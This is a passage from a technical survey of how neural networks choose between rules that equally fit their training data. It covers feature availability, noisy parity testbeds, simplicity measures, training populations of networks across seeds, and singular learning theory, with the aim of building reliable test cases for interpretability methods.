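Earlier studies had looked for such preferences in images, but without separating the two properties this cleanly. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 images, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, and in others shape and texture did. After training, they fitted a linear decoder to the network's internal activity to measure how well it recovered each feature. In both architectures they tried, colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture.

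The same order held in untrained networks. This is useful to a designer because fitting a decoder to an untrained network takes very little compute and may predict which rule the network will follow after training.

Hermann and Lampinen also ran a version that used inputs of 32 bits instead of pictures. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard one that requires a parity-like computation. Networks preferred the easy feature even when its predictivity was 0.8 and the hard feature's was 0.9.

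Two years later Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, disputed that networks rank colour, shape and texture at all. They made ten simple features, including a blue circle, a plus sign and a wavy texture, and trained networks on images that each contained two of them. They then tested the networks on new pairings whose two features suggested different labels, and recorded which feature determined the network's prediction. The features with the most pixels did so most often. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the pixel counts of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed. They found no strong preference for colour, shape or texture after controlling for pixel count and noise.

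They use "noise" to mean anything that makes a feature less dependable. They varied the hue of the blue circle from image to image, shifted the hue toward the green of another class, and left the circle out of some images of its own class. Each change made networks prefer the circle less. Their summary formula subtracts noise from pixel count, but they give no common unit for the two, so nobody can use it to calculate which of two new features a network will prefer.

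The two studies contradict each other less directly than they appear to. Hermann and Lampinen mostly measured what a decoder could recover from inside a network, which can include information the network doesn't use. Wolff and Wolff measured the labels that networks gave to conflicting images. Hermann and Lampinen also drew colour, shape and texture on one object. Wolff and Wolff put their features on separate objects, which made it much easier to change one feature's pixel count alone.

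"Colour" and "shape" are too coarse to describe what a network learns easily. Availability depends on how a particular dataset draws each feature, and a designer may make one feature larger or more consistent without noticing. She can match the pixel counts, or train half of the networks with the sizes swapped and see whether the preference follows the feature or the size. Hermann and colleagues later varied size deliberately, using a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle had four times as many pixels as the square, a standard image network was biased toward the circle even when its colour was less predictive.

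The test images need the same care. Wolff and Wolff tested a network trained on ordinary photographs, using the conflict images that an earlier study had used to show that such networks classify by texture. The texture in those images covers the background as well as the object. When the network chose between shape and texture, it chose shape 21% of the time on the original images. The same network chose shape 66% of the time with the background masked, and 88% when the masked object was also shrunk to half its size. A disagreement set that favours one feature can therefore make a network appear to follow a rule that it would not follow on slightly different images.

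### Noisy parity

Pictures are hard to use in a testbed because many of their properties vary together. Strings of bits give the designer more control, and parity is the most convenient rule for them. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses parity to build datasets with any number of features, each with its own predictivity and availability.

A $k$-parity rule selects $k$ positions in a string of $d$ bits and returns 1 if they contain an odd number of ones. In symbols,

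$$g(x) = \langle x, h \rangle \bmod 2,$$

where $h$ is a string with a 1 at each selected position and $\langle x, h \rangle$ counts the ones that $x$ has there. Paren always selects half of the positions, rounded up, so $k = \lceil d/2 \rceil$.

For example, if the input has five bits, the rule uses three of them. Suppose these are positions 1, 3 and 4, so $h$ is 10110. The input 11010 has the bits 1, 0 and 1 in those positions, which add to 2, so the label is 0. Changing the third bit gives 11110, with a sum of 3 and a label of 1. Changing the second or fifth bit never affects the label.

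Parity is hard to learn because a network that uses only some of the relevant positions does no better than guessing. If it uses positions 1 and 3 but not 4, for example, the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The network has to find the whole set, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with length, from 10 for five bits to 12,870 for sixteen and 705,432 for twenty-two. The length $d$ therefore controls the rule's availability.

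Noisy parity adds a control for predictivity. With probability $1 - \alpha$ the rule returns the wrong label:

$$\hat{g}(x) = (\langle x, h \rangle + \text{Bernoulli}(1 - \alpha)) \bmod 2,$$

where the Bernoulli term is 1 with probability $1 - \alpha$ and 0 otherwise. The predictivity is exactly $\alpha$, whatever the length. (Here $\alpha$ is Paren's symbol for predictivity and has nothing to do with amplification.)

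The type of noise matters. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, whose work Paren builds on, flip each input bit independently with probability $p$. A parity of $k$ bits then gives the right label with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (1 - 2p)^k\right).$$

When each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, a parity of three bits has a predictivity of 76% and a parity of eight bits only 58%. Making the rule longer therefore makes it both less predictive and harder to learn. Flipping bits suits a study of noisy inputs, but Paren's version is better for a testbed because it controls predictivity and ease of learning separately.

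To put several features in one input, Paren's program picks a label, then draws a random string for each feature, with parity matching that label. In a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the examples, it flips one selected bit so that the feature no longer matches the label. It then pads the strings to a common length, joins them and rescales the values so that 0 becomes $-1$, 1 stays $+1$ and padding becomes 0.

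For example, take the five-bit feature above and a three-bit feature that uses its last two positions. For the label 1 the program might draw 11110 and 101. After padding each to six places, the input is

$$(1, 1, 1, 1, -1, 0,\ \ 1, -1, 1, 0, 0, 0).$$

The two strings have eight bits in total, which gives 256 combinations. The features agree on 128 of these (the agreement set), with equal numbers of each label, and disagree on the other 128 (the disagreement set), with 64 in each direction. If both features have a predictivity of 100%, every training example comes from the agreement set. Changing the last bit of 101 gives 100, whose parity is 0, and moves the input into the disagreement set.

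This symmetry removes a weakness of the parentheses task, where a network that rejects everything unfamiliar looks like a NESTED network. It also makes the obvious third rules distinguishable from the single-parity rules, because each single parity accepts half of the disagreement set, while "both parities are odd" rejects all of it and "at least one parity is odd" accepts all of it. Paren's experiments don't include a pair of perfect features, so a designer would have to find suitable lengths through pilot runs.

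### Transformers and multilayer perceptrons

The same length can be easy for one kind of network and too hard for another. Paren compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simpler design in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. Each result is an average of at least five runs.

With a single noiseless feature and 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned 16-bit parities from 8,000 examples, but did worse with more data. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on new strings, where guessing gives 50%. In the last column, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of examples.

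| Training examples | 10 bits | 16 bits | 18 bits | 18 bits, steps scaled to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 100% | 90.2% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 100% | 99.6% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 100% | 73.6% | 50.1% | 100% |
| New examples at every step | 78.5% | 50.1% | 50.0% | not run |

The transformer scored low at 18 bits for two different reasons. With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, it reached 99.3% on its training data but 53.7% on new strings, so it had memorized the examples. With 80,000 examples, it reached only 50.6% on its training data, so it had not yet learned anything. Training for ten times as many steps fixed the problem at this length. At 22 bits, even with ten times the steps, the transformer still fitted 240,000 examples less well than 24,000.

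Some of the averages probably combine very different results from individual runs. At 14 bits and 80,000 examples, the transformer averaged 90.0%, which is what four perfect runs and one at chance would give. The averages are also imprecise, since the last two columns for 8,000 examples describe the same number of steps and the gap between 75.7% and 70.5% is presumably random variation.

When Paren lowered the predictivity of a single feature, the transformer was more robust than the MLP, which tended to memorize the noisy examples, but adding bits hurt the transformer more. Peters and colleagues had found similar robustness when they trained transformers and LSTMs (an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time) to output the majority value of a few selected bits. At modest noise levels, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs.

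Paren's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, and Paren trained it with weight decay, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and a lower learning rate. Weight decay and dropout discourage memorization, so they may account for some of the transformer's tolerance of noise.

Competing features also change what a network can learn. In one experiment, Paren combined a perfectly predictive parity with five short ones that each had a predictivity of 60%. A majority vote of the five would be right about 68% of the time, so a network needs the perfect feature to do well. With 8,000 examples and weak features of four or six bits, both designs struggled to use the perfect feature once it had 10 bits, although both had learned a 16-bit feature when it was the only one, with a tenth of the training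 steps. When the weak features had two bits, which makes each of them a copy of a single bit, the networks could use a perfect feature of up to 12 bits. The easiest competitors therefore did the least harm, although availability alone would suggest the opposite. Perhaps the extra bits in the longer weak features made the training examples easier to memorize.

A designer therefore can't choose two lengths from a table and assume they will be evenly matched. She has to fix the architecture and the number of examples and steps, then test the pair under those conditions. It also helps to train on each feature alone to confirm that the network can learn both.

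### Which rule is simpler?

A designer could use simplicity bias to predict which rule a classifier will learn if everyone agreed on what "simple" means. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary (the border between the two labels) needs to make the best possible use of that feature. In their synthetic data, a single cut separates the positive examples from the negative ones in a linear feature. In a "5-slab" feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands along a line, so separating them takes four cuts.

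In one experiment, networks trained on inputs with one linear feature and many 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly, used only the linear feature. Scrambling its values across examples, which breaks its link to the label, reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the slab features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the linear feature learned the slabs to 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

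Networks still used only the linear feature when it was right 95% of the time and the 7-slab features were always right, and they reached about 95% accuracy on test data. In Paren's experiments with two parities, by contrast, both designs used the more predictive feature at every length tried when given 80,000 examples or more. These results suggest that the strength of simplicity bias varies with the kind of feature and the amount of data.

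Peters and colleagues measure simplicity by sensitivity, which adds up, over all positions in the input, the probability that changing that one bit changes the label:

$$I[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_x\left(f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right).$$

Here $x$ is a uniformly random string, and $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. A parity of three bits has a sensitivity of 3, because flipping any of the three always changes the label.

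Peters and colleagues tested whether transformers favour low sensitivity with what they call a trap. Noise in the inputs often makes the best guess simpler than the true rule. Suppose the true rule accepts a string if three particular bits are all 1, and each bit has a 30% chance of having flipped. Even when all three read 1, the chance that they all started as 1 is only 34%, so the best guess is always "reject", which has a sensitivity of zero. For the trap, the researchers chose a true rule that was almost as accurate on noisy inputs as the best guess but much more sensitive. Transformers converged on the less sensitive function, but learned the true rule when the researchers added a carefully tuned training penalty on low sensitivity. This is good evidence that sensitivity influenced which function they learned, since accuracy was nearly matched and the penalty acted on sensitivity directly,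 though it comes from only one constructed rule on random bits.

Paren lists several other definitions. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), for example, calls a network biased toward simplicity if its output depends on only a few combinations of the input values. The definitions differ in how much a designer can find out before training.

| What "simple" means | Can a designer compute it before training? |
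|---|---|
| Few straight pieces in the decision boundary | Yes for toy data, rarely elsewhere |
| Low sensitivity to single changes | Yes, exactly for short inputs and by sampling for long ones |
| Few bits in a parity | Yes, but it only compares parities |
| Dependence on few combinations of input values | Yes for a rule written as a formula |
| Low frequency, as in smooth image patterns | Yes, if she can isolate the feature in the images |
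| Short shortest program (Kolmogorov complexity) | No, but program length in a chosen language is a stand-in |
| Easy to decode from an untrained network | Yes, by fitting a decoder |
| Learnable by networks with few parameters | No, she has to train networks of several sizes |
| Little computation needed to extract a visual feature | No, she needs a trained network |

These definitions can rank the same two rules in opposite orders. NESTED is EQUAL-COUNT plus a further condition, so EQUAL-COUNT has the shorter description. EQUAL-COUNT also depends on a single combination of the input values, the total count, while NESTED needs the running count after every symbol. EQUAL-COUNT is simpler by both standards.

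Sensitivity reverses the ranking and makes NESTED the simpler rule. At length six, the sensitivity of EQUAL-COUNT is 3.75 and that of NESTED is 0.94. Changing any one symbol in an accepted string makes the numbers of opening and closing parentheses unequal, so both rules then reject it. NESTED scores lower because it rejects nearly every string, which may matter much less in a training set where half of the strings are accepted.

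How simple parity is also depends on the measure. By Morwani and colleagues' definition, a parity of any length is as simple as a linear feature, because it depends on one combination of the input values, the number of ones at the selected positions. But its sensitivity rises with every bit it uses. Paren expects the measures to be highly correlated in practice except for carefully constructed functions, and the rules in these testbeds are carefully constructed.

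## Training many networks and identifying the rule each one follows

A designer who has balanced two rules can influence how often networks learn each one, but she can't decide what a particular network will learn, so she has to train many networks and test each one on the disagreement set. If 5% of networks learn a certain rule, there is a 46% chance that none in a batch of 15 will learn it, and she needs 59 networks for a 95% chance of getting at least one that does.

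Averaging over many networks can also hide what they learned. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 small language models per setting to turn statements into questions. As in the 2020 study by McCoy and colleagues, every training question fitted both the main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule. In one setting, the models followed the main-clause rule on about 80% of the test questions on average. Individual models scored either between 80% and 100% or close to 0%, and those close to 0% had learned the first-auxiliary rule.

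### Which settings to vary

Li and colleagues used separate seeds for the initial weights and for the order of the training data. In each setting they combined five weight seeds with three data orders, which makes 15 runs. They varied three other things:

- depth, with one, two or three layers
- width, with two or four attention heads per layer (a head is a component that gathers information from other positions in the string)
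- weight decay, with strengths of 0, 0.001 and 0.01

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights that do nothing to reduce the error tend to approach zero. The 18 combinations gave 270 transformers, all with an ID accuracy of at least 99%. The largest had about 153,000 parameters, and training took around 25 hours of computing on H100 chips.

Li and colleagues measured OOD accuracy as the share of disagreement strings that a network rejects, so a network scores 100% if it follows NESTED and 0% if it follows EQUAL-COUNT.

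| Layers | Networks | OOD accuracy of exactly 0% | OOD accuracy of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

The rule a network learned depended heavily on its depth. One-layer networks never learned NESTED. Two-layer networks tended toward it, and only 2% of them scored below 20%. Three-layer networks varied the most, with 20 of the 90 scoring below 10%.

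Weight decay made EQUAL-COUNT more common among networks with one or three layers, and NESTED more common among those with two. If weight decay favoured simpler rules and one rule were simpler for every network, that rule should have become more common at all three depths. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the training settings.

The number of heads had no significant effect. However, the four-head networks had the same number of parameters as the two-head networks, because the heads divided up a fixed number of units. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect from larger layers.

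The seed for the initial weights and the seed for the data order had about equal influence on OOD accuracy. Changing either one alone often moved it by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

If a researcher tests an interpretability method on one-layer EQUAL-COUNT networks and two-layer NESTED networks, the method could succeed by responding to the number of layers rather than the rule. Networks that differ only in their seeds make a fairer test, so she needs settings in which some seeds produce each rule. Changing the architecture can remove one of the rules. All the LSTMs that Li and colleagues trained had an OOD accuracy above 60%, so none had learned EQUAL-COUNT. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* also reports that LSTMs consistently learn the hierarchical rule.

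Li and colleagues kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, at 0.0001 throughout. It may be worth varying too. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not in the test data. This held for several architectures and for data ranging from parities to photographs of faces.

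Their explanation starts with a network that has learned the easy spurious feature and so mislabels the few training examples that contradict it. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confident in these wrong labels, and the usual training loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose one example in ten contradicts the feature. If the network's output for its chosen label exceeds its output for the other label by 1 on every example, the contradicting examples account for 32% of the total loss. If the margin grows to 5, they account for 99%, and training then mostly consists of correcting them.

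This mechanism requires training examples that contradict the spurious feature. Such examples made up 10% of the parity data and 2.5% of a dataset of coloured digits, but an agreement set contains none. The learning rate might still affect which of two rules that fit the data perfectly a network learns, but Barsbey and colleagues' results are not evidence that it does. A designer can try different learning rates, but should keep the rate fixed while comparing other settings.

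### Comparing labels string by string

Before deciding which rule each network follows, the researcher discards any network with low ID accuracy, since it may get a middling OOD score because it hasn't learned the task. She then runs the rest on the disagreement set and records each label as well as the total. The 15 disagreement strings of length six show why the individual labels matter.

| First symbol | Disagreement strings of length six |
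|---|---|
| Opening | "())(()", "())()(", "()))((", "()())(", "(()))(" |
| Closing | ")))(((", "))()((", "))(()(", "))((()", ")())((", ")()()(", ")()(()", ")(())(", ")(()()", ")((())" |

FIRST-SYMBOL accepts the five strings in the top row and rejects the ten in the bottom row, so its OOD accuracy is 67%. The labels distinguish it from a network that follows NESTED but makes random mistakes, which could have the same accuracy. There are 3,003 ways to choose ten strings from 15, so such a network would be very unlikely to reject exactly these ten.

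A rule that accepts a string if its last symbol is a closing parenthesis also rejects ten of the 15, but not the same ten. It gives the same label as FIRST-SYMBOL to only seven strings. Two networks can therefore have identical scores and label more than half of the disagreement set differently.

The researcher should compare each network's labels with those of every candidate rule and with those of the other networks. Two networks that each reject a random 55% of the strings will agree on about half of them. If they agree on nearly all of them, they probably follow the same rule, even if it isn't one of the candidates. High agreement is weaker evidence of a shared rule when the rejection rates are close to 0% or 100%, since two networks that each reject 95% of the strings must agree on at least 90%.

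The 270 networks form more than 36,000 pairs, so Li and colleagues used a clustering plot. They described each network by its output probabilities on the OOD strings and applied t-SNE, which maps similar items close together. Networks that leaned toward EQUAL-COUNT and networks that leaned toward NESTED occupied separate regions, and a small third cluster stood apart from both. Distances on a t-SNE map can be misleading, so a cluster like this is a reason to go back to the labels and look for a shared rule.

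### The FIRST-SYMBOL networks

The third cluster contained 18 networks whose OOD labels were nearly identical and followed FIRST-SYMBOL. Their OOD accuracy was about 55%. All 18 were among the 30 networks trained with one layer and no weight decay. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay followed EQUAL-COUNT.

FIRST-SYMBOL alone would label only three quarters of the ID strings correctly, but these networks labelled at least 99% correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain a "vestigial" circuit left over from early in training. Under this hypothesis, a network first learns to check the first symbol because doing so is more accurate than guessing. It later learns a better method and learns to suppress the check on ID strings. It is never trained on OOD strings, so the check still determines their labels.

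Li and colleagues give two kinds of evidence. First, earlier research suggests that weight decay removes circuits a network no longer needs, which would explain why the cluster appears only without weight decay. Second, most one-layer networks seem to go through a FIRST-SYMBOL phase, including many that end up following EQUAL-COUNT. They saved each network at five points during training, and the one-layer networks with an OOD accuracy between 54% and 56% at those points almost always sorted strings by their first symbol. Networks with two or three layers also passed through that range, but their labels did not follow the first symbol.

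This evidence is indirect. A stronger test would locate the circuit, remove it and check whether the network then follows EQUAL-COUNT.

A single rule also accounts for the labels both ID and OOD. It accepts a string if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and begins with an opening one. Every nested string meets both conditions, and every rejected training string has unequal numbers, so the rule fits the training data perfectly. Strings in the disagreement set always have equal numbers, so the rule labels them by their first symbol alone, as FIRST-SYMBOL does. The rule amounts to NESTED with the running count checked only at the first symbol.

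The agreement and disagreement sets together contain every possible string, so a network that labels ID strings correctly and follows FIRST-SYMBOL OOD must be computing this combined rule, however it does so internally. The leftover-circuit hypothesis may still explain where the first-symbol check came from and why weight decay removes it, but a network can reach high ID accuracy without suppression. The answer key should also include the combined rule. Otherwise the researcher would mark a method wrong for correctly reporting that one of these networks both compares the numbers of parentheses and checks the first symbol.

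### A maze experiment that needed a better description

Researchers can also misdescribe a rule when its label seems obvious. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent, a network that chooses moves, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem, which suggests it had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

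Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result by training more than 1,000 agents. They first noticed that the agent received a shrunken picture of the maze in which the line was invisible about half of the time and the gem about 20% of the time. They then built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, and tested each one in 1,000 mazes. Most still chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line, so a preference for colour could not be the whole explanation.

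The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could find the yellow line using either of those grids. A red line on a black background is invisible in the green grid, so an agent that relies on this grid will go to the gem. In the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the original yellow one, so the same agent will go to the line. Its choices would look like a preference for colour in one test and for shape in the other, although it detects its target the same way both times. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that agents learned to detect the target through a particular colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary and could change with the seed.

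This description fits better but is incomplete. If it were complete, an agent's choice between a red and a green line should largely predict its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, but it accounted for only 56% of the variation. In another experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where the target appears only in the red grid. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in that grid, so all of these agents should have preferred the yellow line to a red gem. They split roughly evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

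They also took two measurements that a study of classifiers should imitate. The first was how often an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible one by accident. This happened about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. The second was the number of steps each agent took, because an agent that wanders at random has no preference worth interpreting. A random agent took about 96 steps, compared with 4 for a trained one.

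Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. More than half of all populations of 270 agents would contain no example of an outcome this rare.

### When most networks learn neither rule

With pairs of groups, networks may rarely learn either rule the designer had in mind. Researchers trained 100 networks on the full agreement set of S5 and A5 × Z/2Z, changing only the initial weights. About 4% learned the whole S5 table, about 6% learned the A5 × Z/2Z table, and about 90% learned neither, although they fitted the training pairs. Ten successes are too few to show which group networks favour, since the underlying share of S5 among successful networks could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

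A larger experiment trained 10,000 networks using the smaller groups S4 and A4 × Z/2Z. About 650 networks (6.5%) learned S4, about 50 (0.5%) learned A4 × Z/2Z, and the other 93% learned neither. Among the networks that learned one of the two groups, there was a clear preference for S4.

With the pair built from Z/48Z, the only group that networks learned was Z/48Z × Z/2Z. This group is commutative (the order of two elements doesn't affect their product), and the other group is not. Perhaps networks learn the commutative group because it is simpler, but the researchers could not find a measure of group complexity that predicted which group networks learned more often in every pair. Under these training conditions, this pair can't test whether a method tells the two rules apart, because a method that always named the commutative group would be right about every network that had learned a group.

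The S5 pair is still useful, but at a rate of 4%, a researcher has to train about 1,250 networks to get 50 that follow S5. She also has to allow "neither" as an answer, which makes even a small error rate matter. Suppose a method recognizes all four S5 networks in a population of 100 but also reports S5 for 5% of the 90 that learned neither group. That adds four or five false reports, so at least half of its S5 reports would be wrong. The networks that learned neither group are therefore a demanding test of whether a method reports rules that aren't there.

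Networks that learned neither group can't be used to test a method's account of what they do compute, because nobody knows the right answer. Some may follow a rule that nobody has identified. Networks that learned one of the groups stopped changing their answers late in training. The others often kept changing theirs on pairs outside the training set, but many of them also stopped, and these are the best place to look for a third rule. Leaving out every network that learned neither group would give a cleaner answer key, but the method's score would then measure its performance on only an unusual tenth of the networks.

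### Whether rule-following is all-or-nothing

Li and colleagues describe rule-following as "a categorical phenomenon, not a continuum" and cite two earlier studies in support. If they are right, a researcher can assign nearly every network to a rule and treat the few exceptions as errors.

One of the two is an earlier version of Zhao and colleagues' work. In the question-formation experiments of the current version, most six-layer networks in one setting applied the main-clause rule to 100% of the test questions, and some applied it to 0%. Zhao and colleagues confirmed the two peaks in these scores with a dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. The peaks remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the peaks were not an artifact of marking each answer right or wrong.

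Three-layer networks trained on the same data instead had scores that formed one peak at around 70%, and few reached 100%. Zhao and colleagues think these networks were too small to learn either rule systematically. That is plausible, but an accuracy of 70% could also come from a third rule, as with FIRST-SYMBOL. Only comparing individual answers would show which explanation is right.

The other study, *Sometimes I am a Tree*, also used question formation and followed OOD accuracy during training. The researchers trained 50 networks on each mixture of data, measured OOD accuracy every 2,000 steps, and averaged the size of the changes:

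$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} |Acc_t - Acc_{t-1}|,$$

where $T$ is the set of measurements. They call this total variation. A network that alternates between 30% and 70% has a total variation of 40 percentage points, even if its ID accuracy never moves from 100%.

For all five mixtures, the stable networks ended with scores of either 0% or 100%, and less stable networks applied a rule less consistently. The scores formed two clear peaks only when the researchers excluded the unstable networks. The evidence therefore supports the all-or-nothing claim only for stable networks.

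Training can also stabilize without the network adopting a general rule. The training data included statements that the network only had to repeat, all with a clause in the middle of the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The researchers varied how many different sentence structures these statements had. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the main-clause rule only to sentence structures they had seen. With five to 20 structures, training became unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably adopted the main-clause rule. When the data contained no statements with a clause in the middle, none of the 50 networks learned the main-clause rule.

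Mixed cases are common in the parentheses population too. Li and colleagues counted a network as settled if its OOD accuracy reached 20% or less, or 80% or more, and stayed there for almost all of the remaining training. Only 53% of the transformers met this criterion. The upper peak in their final scores is near 90%, and only three of the 270 networks rejected every OOD string. Training stopped after a million strings, and some of the others may have needed more, since networks that settled on NESTED often did so long after they had learned to classify the ID strings correctly.

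How many networks count as following a rule depends on the cutoff. *Sometimes I am a Tree* requires a score above 95% or below 5%, much stricter than cutoffs of 80% and 20%. A researcher should choose the cutoff before she runs any interpretability method, put the networks in between in a separate category, and check whether a different cutoff would change the method's score. She should also look at the exceptions. If a network rejects 90% of the disagreement set and the strings it accepts have something in common, it probably follows a rule missing from her list. If those strings change from one checkpoint to the next, the network hasn't settled yet, and she can train it longer.

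## Why a network settles on one rule, and how training data can change it

Changing only the seed can make a network learn NESTED instead of EQUAL-COUNT, but in many settings networks learn one rule far more often than the other. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a quantitative explanation. Roughly, a network is more likely to learn a rule if more settings of its weights implement that rule. Wang and Murfet used this idea to choose training strings that change how often networks learn each rule.

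### Measuring the room around a solution

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Suppose it arrives at weights $w^*$, where no small change lowers the loss any further. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks toward zero, this volume shrinks roughly as a power of it:

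$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) named the exponent $\lambda$ the local learning coefficient (LLC). (The full formula has an extra logarithmic factor, which disappears in the simplest cases.) Halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so the LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum.

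Lau and colleagues give two examples with two weights. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weight settings with loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, and the LLC is 1. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, the LLC is 1/4. Making $\varepsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first area by a factor of 10,000 and the second by a factor of only about 10. The second loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the other weight can then vary freely.

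A lower LLC therefore means that the data constrain the weights less. If the loss curves upward in every direction, as classical statistics usually assumes, the LLC is half the number of weights. In neural networks it can be much lower, because many changes to the weights don't affect the output. The same solution can also have a different LLC on a different training dataset.

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with 100,000 weights. Researchers instead start from the trained weights, take many small gradient steps with added noise, and keep the weights from drifting far. The estimate is

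$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\overline{L_n(w)} - L_n(w^*)\right),$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ training examples, the bar means an average over the noisy steps, and $\beta$, which Lau and colleagues set to $1/\log n$, controls how far the weights spread. If the loss barely rises when the weights move, the estimated LLC is low.

### The odds of one solution over another

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of adjusting one setting step by step. After $n$ examples, a setting's probability is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, multiplied by whatever probability it had at the start. A setting whose loss is $1/n$ above the minimum is about a third as probable as the best one, and a setting $10/n$ above it is about 22,000 times less probable. So almost all the probability near a solution lies in the region where the loss is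 within a few multiples of $1/n$ of the minimum, and the volume of that region is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. For two solutions A and B with equal loss, this gives

$$\log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n.$$

If B's LLC is 1 higher than A's and there are a million training examples, the log-odds are $\log 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$, so A is about a million times more probable than B. A difference of a half would give odds of about a thousand to one. The formula omits smaller terms, which could change these odds by a factor of ten or more. Because $n$ counts independent examples, and the parentheses networks' training data has 200,000 distinct strings, a difference of 1 would give odds of about 200,000 to one for those networks.

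If the losses differ, the log-odds have a second term, $n(L_B - L_A)$, which grows much faster than the first as the amount of data increases. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) lists one solution of a toy network with an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.0687, and another with an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The simpler solution is more probable under the formula up to about 450 examples, and the more accurate one is more probable after that. When two rules fit the data equally well, more data should only strengthen the preference for the one with the lower LLC.

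For real classifiers, though, equal loss is an approximation, because perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee it. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out that enlarging the weights of a ReLU network that already labels every training example correctly makes its outputs more confident, which lowers the loss without changing any of its predicted labels. With a million examples, a difference in loss of 0.000014 matters as much as a difference of 1 in the LLC.

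### Whether gradient descent follows these odds

Researchers train these networks by gradient descent, so applying the formula assumes that gradient descent tends to find the solutions that are probable under Bayesian learning. Wang and Murfet describe this as a hypothesis with some support, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the link to ordinary training conjectural.

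The main evidence for it comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. For each experiment they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks, mostly stopping each one as soon as it fitted the training data, and counted how often the networks produced each pattern of labels on a test set. They compared these frequencies with the probability that a network with random weights would produce the same labels, given that it fitted the training data. The two agreed closely for several architectures and datasets, and choices such as batch size had smaller effects. However, they estimated the probability for random weights with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

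A more direct test is to draw weights at random until a network fits the training data. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 such networks for a training set of 16 handwritten digits, all zeros and sevens. These networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new digits, against 96.3% for networks trained by gradient descent. An earlier study had found almost no gap. Peleg and Hein attribute that result to starting weights so large that gradient descent practically stopped once it fitted the data.

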